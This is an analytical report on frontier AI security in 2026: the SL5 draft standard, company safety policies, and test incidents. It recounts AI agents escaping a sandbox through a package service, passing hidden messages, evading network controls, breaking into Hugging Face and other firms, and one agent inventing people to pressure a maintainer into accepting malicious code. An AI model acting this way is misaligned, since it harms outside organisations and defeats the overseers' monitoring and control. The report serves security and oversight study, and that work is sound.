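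A company might still choose one of the higher rates, because the cap is not the only barrier. Data that leaves an enclave remains inside the SL5 Network, so a thief would also need a way to get it across the air gap. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* also calls for traffic monitoring and regular tests in which someone tries to get data out. But the cap does not apply to the encrypted drives used for large transfers, so the people who handle those drives need especially close supervision.

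The cap could also prevent developers from training one model across several data centres. Sites that train together regularly exchange updates to the weights. Without compression, an update is about as large as the model, so a connection fast enough to carry the updates is also fast enough to steal the weights. At 10 Mbit/s, each exchange for a 1-terabyte model would take about nine days.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest a speculative alternative in which developers run RL at separate sites and someone carries the updates between them on drives once a day. They also ask whether long-distance links can withstand a top state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. NIST's draft identifies the same weakness in multi-site training, and Mondaq reports that attackers could intercept traffic on public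 networks. If nobody can secure these links, a developer at SL5 may have to put all the accelerators for a run at one site and find enough electricity for them there.

### Screening incoming data

Under the draft, all outside data first enters a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools search the data for poisoned training examples, malicious code and jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards). Data that fails these checks stays in quarantine. The rule applies to anything a model might read, including evaluation questions, images and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for higher-risk material such as training data.

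Thiergart and colleagues describe detecting such content as an open research problem and consider the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require companies to invest in better detection but accept that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

Human review adds limited protection. Reviewers only have to examine data that the tools have flagged or could not process, and they may check a sample if there is too much. If an attacker plants a document that the tools can process and do not flag, nobody is required to look at it. The developer must record which version of the tools screened which data, so that it can scan the data again when the tools improve. A later scan might find the planted document, but a model may already have trained on it.

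Staging areas reliably prevent an attacker from steering a run from day to day through live web pages, because a model or employee inside the network cannot fetch a file directly from an outside server. The attacker has to prepare everything in advance, and it may not pass the screening.

### Shielded sites and two-person access

Every part of the SL5 Network, including the desks where people use it, must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to the rules US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, and the draft standard prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The draft also prohibits wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls inside.

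Red Zones also need shielding against emanations. Within the enclaves, racks that process covered models need their own enclosures, which weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies could intercept these signals and that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to send messages. They are not sure that racks need the full 100 decibels.

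The developer's chief security officer or site manager would certify that the building complies. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Their doubt is reasonable because an executive whose company is waiting to start a training run has a strong incentive to approve the building. An independent assessor would be more credible, even without government involvement.

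At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Sensitive commands, particularly those that involve covered weights or their encryption keys, also need two people's approval. A company could enforce this by dividing a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

### Staff sensitivity levels

The draft grades every job by its access to covered models and critical systems, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors staff more closely at higher levels.

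| Level | Screening | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | As above, plus interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | As at SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

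Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, must have a SenL-5 escort throughout. Taken literally, this rule would cause a serious staffing problem, because researchers have to use the SL5 Network from inside a Red Zone. Each would need either the clearance meant for custodians or an escort all day. The June text on vetting refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, and a rule limited to the enclaves would be much easier to follow.

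Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is good enough. A company can use only sources lawfully open to it, which do not include intelligence files on foreign recruiters. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict staff monitoring. The draft does not yet define equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens.

The June revision, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, gives companies two options. A company could enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides on their clearance, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Or it could use the SenL levels on its own, preferably with information from the government. The revision describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research. Some government help may now be available, since Just Security reports that a 2026 presidential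 memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways for US agencies to work with willing AI companies.

Government vetting would make companies more likely to detect a planted spy, but even a thorough investigation cannot rule out someone who decides to sell secrets years later. Companies that cannot get government vetting have more reason to require two-person access. Extending SenL-5 to most researchers would be expensive, and a company would have to vet and monitor far more people at a level where its methods are weakest.

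### When the model is the insider

Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. They class this as a distinct form of insider threat. Version 0.1 nevertheless contains no measures specific to such models because, they argue, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against models. They expect later versions to address the threat more directly.

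The standard's protections against weight theft also help contain a model that tries to escape. The cap slows the copying of weights, whether by a spy or by the model itself. With a full air gap, an agent that broke out of its confined machine would reach the developer's own systems but not an outside company's server. This would probably have kept the OpenAI incidents of summer 2026 inside the company.

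The agent could still do a great deal of harm inside the SL5 Network, which contains valuable research and less protected models. The draft says little about how to build the confined machines beyond limiting their privileges. An SL5 Network will also need logging and authentication services. OpenAI's test agents got out through services like these, and an agent could do the same through any that connect its confined machine to the rest of the network.

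The overlap is weakest for sabotage. Staff vetting and two-person rules deal with people, but a model that automates research may write much of the code that the developer tests and signs, and may help to review it. The draft has rules against outside data that fools an AI code reviewer, but none for a reviewer that is untrustworthy. If such a model inserted a subtle flaw into a training program that then passed its tests, the developer would sign the flawed program and run it next to the weights.

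An early addition to the standard could bar any model from approving code that it or a closely related model wrote. Another could require the developer to plant flaws in some programs and measure how many the reviewers catch. Neither rule requires new chips or buildings, which may be why neither fits a version limited to measures with long lead times. But a company close to automating its research would need both rules at least as soon as it needs shielded walls.

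### Can developers be ready in time?

The timetable is tight even for the measures the draft covers. The draft notes that OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, while the Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, says that on the default path AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

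Accelerator chips may cause the longest delay. Current commercial accelerators lack some of the protections the enclaves need, and the more promising alternatives, such as Ascend-CC, are research designs. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. It also gives no overall cost, so a company cannot easily compare the cost of meeting the standard with the losses it might prevent.

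Little practical testing of the design is public. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. These could show how much code signing delays research and how much output a large group of research agents needs, which would help companies choose an output cap. Attacks on the mock sites would be more informative, especially if some attackers had valid staff credentials.

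In the meantime, a developer can start with the parts that are useful at any security level. It can ask chip makers for the missing features, reserve space for an isolated site, and measure how much data its models send out during normal work. If its models can automate research before the site is ready, the developer will have to run them on less secure systems or wait.

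## Company rules that tie security to capability

A company that adopts the SL5 draft still decides which models need that protection. Most frontier developers already make a similar choice in a published safety policy, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

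A company that ties security to capability doesn't have to pay for extra security on harmless models, but it has to detect a dangerous capability soon after it emerges and have the safeguards ready by then. Otherwise it must stop work or accept the risk.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use thresholds, but their policies bind them to different degrees.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
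|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a top threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | AI research runs with almost no human involvement |
| Security it triggers | Research into stronger security and logging of AI development; about SL4 recommended for the whole industry | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | About SL4, as a recommendation |
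| Stage | Development and release | Development and release | From when a model has the capability |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google |
| If safeguards are not ready | Must delay only in certain competitive situations | Must hold the model back, but may relax its rules if a rival lacks safeguards | May halt work, but its measures may depend on what rivals do |

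### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained that promise in May 2025.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 included a security standard for model weights. A model needed this protection if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or fully automate entry-level AI research.

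Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. According to AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, the standard was meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

Anthropic (2026) still lists its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 on its policy updates page. Under these non-binding plans, nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. Employees would need a hardware key, a reason and approval to get temporary access. Researchers would use tools that work without direct access to the weights, and company computers would run only approved programs. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait to detect anyone who accessed them.

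On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. The standard could therefore have stopped covering a senior engineer who planned to steal and sell the weights without any government involvement.

For the weapons threshold, Anthropic argued that the threat depends on many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic was mainly concerned that AI systems would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require stealing weights.

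The argument about weapons is only partly convincing. A jailbreak may well be the easier route, but a single thief could publish the weights, after which Anthropic could not fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The number of people who might eventually use a stolen model therefore depends little on how many employees could steal it.

AI Lab Watch objects that many attackers can hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. It suspects that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The timing is consistent with this. On RAND's scale, protection against insiders begins at SL3, so the narrower ASL-3 standard is probably weaker than SL3 in this respect.

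### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 if a model can replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. For the industry, it recommends much stronger security than that minimum, roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

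For AI that automates AI research, Anthropic again recommends security of roughly SL4, and protection against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The recommendations therefore cover the insiders that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3, but its own plans address them mainly through monitoring.

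Anthropic publishes a roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report covering released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security and sandboxing during training and evaluation in its table of contents.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report and decide whether development and deployment can continue. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

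The policy requires Anthropic to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic must also delay the model if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good.

Neither situation is likely to be common. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also struggle to get strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. In an ordinary close race, then, the policy leaves any delay to the company's judgement. However, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

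Most of the later revisions were smaller. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents are sensitive.

Version 3.4 also revised the automated-research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, developers initially use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

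Under the July revision, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall rate the same. This is reasonable for detecting runaway acceleration, but less suitable for deciding how well to guard the weights. A model that does much of a company's research is valuable to a thief even if chip shortages keep overall progress steady.

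GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

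On 5 November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had access to extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR published about the acceleration.

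Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration.

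Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. AI Lab Watch describes ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic had not yet specified that standard, and it has since redefined the threshold. Even so, nine months after rewriting the policy, Anthropic reached a similar threshold without a binding requirement to protect against such theft.

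According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security around the weights and improve alignment. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at flagging misuse.

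It had also imposed a 14-day waiting period after training, during which a model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

The training delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for security even when no rule requires it. The timing is also useful, because a company that improves its defences before pretraining can protect every checkpoint of the new model. But Amodei's account gives no security level that Anthropic must reach by January, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resumes training because the security work is finished or because rivals are catching up.

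### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for capability that could create new ones. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

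OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. A High model could therefore finish training before the safeguards against misuse by customers are ready. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also control the risk from the unreleased model, including what it might do inside the company.

Model weights need protection before release at both levels. METR quotes another passage of the framework, under which High models also need "appropriate security controls as they are developed".

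OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's framework gives less detail about how strong the security must be. AI Lab Watch found that the High standard covers sensible themes but does not identify the attackers it should stop, and thought it sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI left the Critical security standard for later.

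That standard became urgent on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold in any category. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

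Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August after it concluded that Astra might have reached the threshold. Pausing before confirmation is a sensible way to apply the Critical rule, because a model may have a capability for weeks before testing confirms it. If OpenAI waited for the final result, much of the development would be over before its safeguards for that stage began.

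On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. The company does not appear to have published a finished replacement by late November.

It is not entirely clear who carries out the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

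OpenAI's practice has gone beyond its 2025 framework. In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. The 2025 framework gave the group a firmer role. The difference may be only loose wording, but the new framework should make clear whether the group must review these decisions, because a review that leadership can skip provides little protection when a launch is late.

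### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was in force when METR surveyed company policies in December 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody took precautions. The levels cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as well as AI research and misalignment.

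For several of these levels, Google recommends a security level on RAND's scale. It is the only one of the three companies to do this throughout, which gives outsiders a clearer reference point than OpenAI's wording. AI Lab Watch reports that the recommendations range from SL2 to SL4, with about SL4 once humans are largely out of the AI research process and about SL3 for slightly less capable systems. That report predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Google may have changed the levels since.

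The recommendations depend on a model's capabilities, so they can apply before Google releases the model. METR lists Google among the companies that set conditions for halting development and deployment.

But Google repeatedly describes its planned measures as recommendations for the industry, and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. If a Google model reached the top research threshold while a rival remained at SL2, Google could stay below SL4 without breaking its policy.

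AI Lab Watch found no accountability mechanisms in Google's security plans and no details that would make the plans credible, but METR credited Google with some accountability measures. Google itself decides whether to follow its recommendations.

### An independent assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it recorded a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

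In one part of their model policy, the company measures how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. If the danger reaches a set threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching one, or the company pauses. Both thresholds should be clear enough for an outsider to check.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

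Weight security is part of the risk treatment category, where the median score was 21% and the combined best practice scored 54%. The category covers measures against theft and against models copying themselves out, as well as safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. A company's score is therefore only a rough guide to its security promises.

The policies were also weak on decision-making. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median was zero.

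Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. The scores are more useful for showing whether an outsider could predict from a policy what the company will do. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite, version 3.0, which would probably lose points for its weaker commitments and gain some for its regular reports.

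### Do the promises hold when they fall due?

AI Lab Watch makes two main criticisms of the security plans. The first is that they aim too low. It argues that SL3 or SL4 is far from enough for models that greatly speed up AI research, because a developer has little room to put safety first if thieves can immediately copy its model. Like the SL5 Task Force, it thinks companies must begin SL5 work years before they need it.

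Its other criticism is that companies are unlikely to follow even their current plans. It found no sign in 2025 that Anthropic was on track to keep state attackers out by 2027. Thiergart's estimate from the same year, that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, gives this criticism some support.

The record since then is mixed, but it supports the critics more than the companies. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in the same month it activated the standard, and dropped its unconditional promise before it reached the threshold for state-proof security. Stelling and colleagues also found cases where companies weakened commitments without a clear justification. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments. However, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed important training in 2026, and OpenAI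 held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies' main defence is that they face competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose influence over safety. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for this reason. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

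This defence is stronger for safeguards against misuse than for weight security. If a rival sells an equally capable model without refusals, malicious customers will use that model instead, and a careful company's refusals will prevent little harm. But a rival's poor security makes a careful company's security pointless only if thieves can steal an equally capable model from the rival, which they can't do if the careful company's model is the most capable.

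Rules that depend on rivals can also lower standards across the industry. If three companies have SL3 security and one falls to SL2, another could cite this to justify security only slightly above SL2, and the third could then cite both. OpenAI tries to prevent this by setting conditions for relaxing a requirement. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

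AI Lab Watch suggested that companies publish the level of security they would want if competition were not a concern, and admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic's industry recommendations now do much of this, though at about SL4 rather than the SL5 that AI Lab Watch wanted. The recommendations are weaker than a promise, but they let outsiders compare what Anthropic does with what it considers adequate.

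Conditional promises would be more useful if companies could check one another's security. AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot easily demonstrate its security level, so each has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and he wants legislation to include them. If every leading developer had them, Anthropic could obtain the evidence about competitors that its delay rule requires. The evaluators would also need permission to attempt to steal the weights, a test that RAND recommends at SL3 and above.

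## When tests reached live systems in 2026

Company safety policies deal mainly with stolen weights and with models that are ready for use. In the summer of 2026, however, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of outside organisations while testers were measuring how well the models could hack. All of these were accidental deployments, but for quite different reasons.

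### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran several models on it in July, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to another of these models, an internal research model similar in scale to Sol. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never planned to release it, so a check at release would never have applied to it.

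The test lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get. The company had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. It also ran the test without its usual system prompts (standing instructions to a model) or the automated reviewer that checks a model's actions. OpenAI was already using monitors on many training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use them on these evaluations.

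Some of these gaps are explained by the test's purpose, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. But a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI later ran its current monitor on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

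With so few other safeguards in place, OpenAI depended heavily on the sandbox. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the intended isolation. Each agent worked in a separate container with no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through an internal service that fetched them. In most tests, including the ones that went wrong, OpenAI also intended the agents to have no contact with one another.

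### Several barriers that depended on one service

Compromising one component, the package service, could defeat several barriers that looked independent on paper. Every sandbox could reach the service, and the service could reach the internet. On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for one another, which ended the separation between test runs. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped one agent, but it got around them through the same service.

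Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

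The best count of the agents comes from an investigation by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was a single run of one of two models on one task. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

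METR and Redwood took no payment and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked and how far the break-in extended. The account of which barriers failed therefore comes from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, four days after the announcement, and so learned that OpenAI's own models were responsible. OpenAI began containing them that day, 12 days after they had got online.

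### Warning signs from May onwards

OpenAI traced the behaviour to 8 May, when it gave an agent in a training run a task that depended on online files. The agent had no internet access, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own.

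By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

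The service broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

The decision of 27 June was probably the most harmful, because it came two weeks before the break-in and the responders already knew that the agents were communicating. It is also understandable, since an alert about hacking looks normal during a hacking test and the staff on call had to judge on the spot which activity went too far. Testers could write down beforehand what ends a run, such as any connection to an outside address. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

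The early July response failed for a different reason. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They repaired a damaged service but left in place the models that had damaged it, which had the same reasons to try again.

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident publicly on 21 July. It called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the earlier signs, which became public in August. A regulator or customer who relied on the first statement would have thought a well-guarded system had failed without warning.

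### Test environments that nobody had closed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs, in three incidents, led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began the review. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

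Claude could reach the internet without escaping its test environment. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several developers, supplied the environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left it connected. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. As at OpenAI, the tests ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but the models had been through their safety training.

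In the first incident, the made-up company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

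These cases were hard to find afterwards because they were so rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports a similarly low rate of fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. A tester could have caught the mistake much more easily before the first run by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment.

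Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also got into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. This was separate from the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI had one failure in its own sandbox and another at a contractor.

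Google's case took longest to become public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google argued that it did not need to announce the incident because Gemini had stopped before doing further damage and the safety checks had worked as intended.

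That is a poor reason for not disclosing the case, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems of three companies. Disclosure also helps other developers find their own cases. Anthropic looked for its cases only because OpenAI had published one. If Google had found and announced its case in May, Anthropic might have checked its tests two months earlier.

Irregular maintains that all these disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios, which supports Woodward's objection. It has since reported a fourth.

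### AISI's runs with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own case in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly to download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with these models, and such an attacker would have both advantages.

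In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, or otherwise went beyond the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were by Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert human.

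AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. The team caught the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. In earlier years, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

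AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, but this can still reasonably be called an accidental deployment, because the agents' permission to download tools did not extend to deceiving strangers. The agents also got around the separation between runs, as OpenAI's agents had. One left public messages and accounts online, which later agents found and used. Testers who connect separate agents to the internet should assume that the agents can communicate with each other.

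AISI's 8% rate is not comparable to the rate in Anthropic's review, although it is about 2,000 times as high. Anthropic searched a huge number of runs for actual break-ins, and many of those runs may never have had an internet connection. AISI looked at a small set of difficult challenges in which every agent was online, and it also counted failed attempts.

### Why the type of failure matters

The Record describes the Hugging Face incident as a genuine sandbox escape, unlike the misconfigured tests at Irregular. The AISI runs are a third type of failure, and each type has a different remedy.

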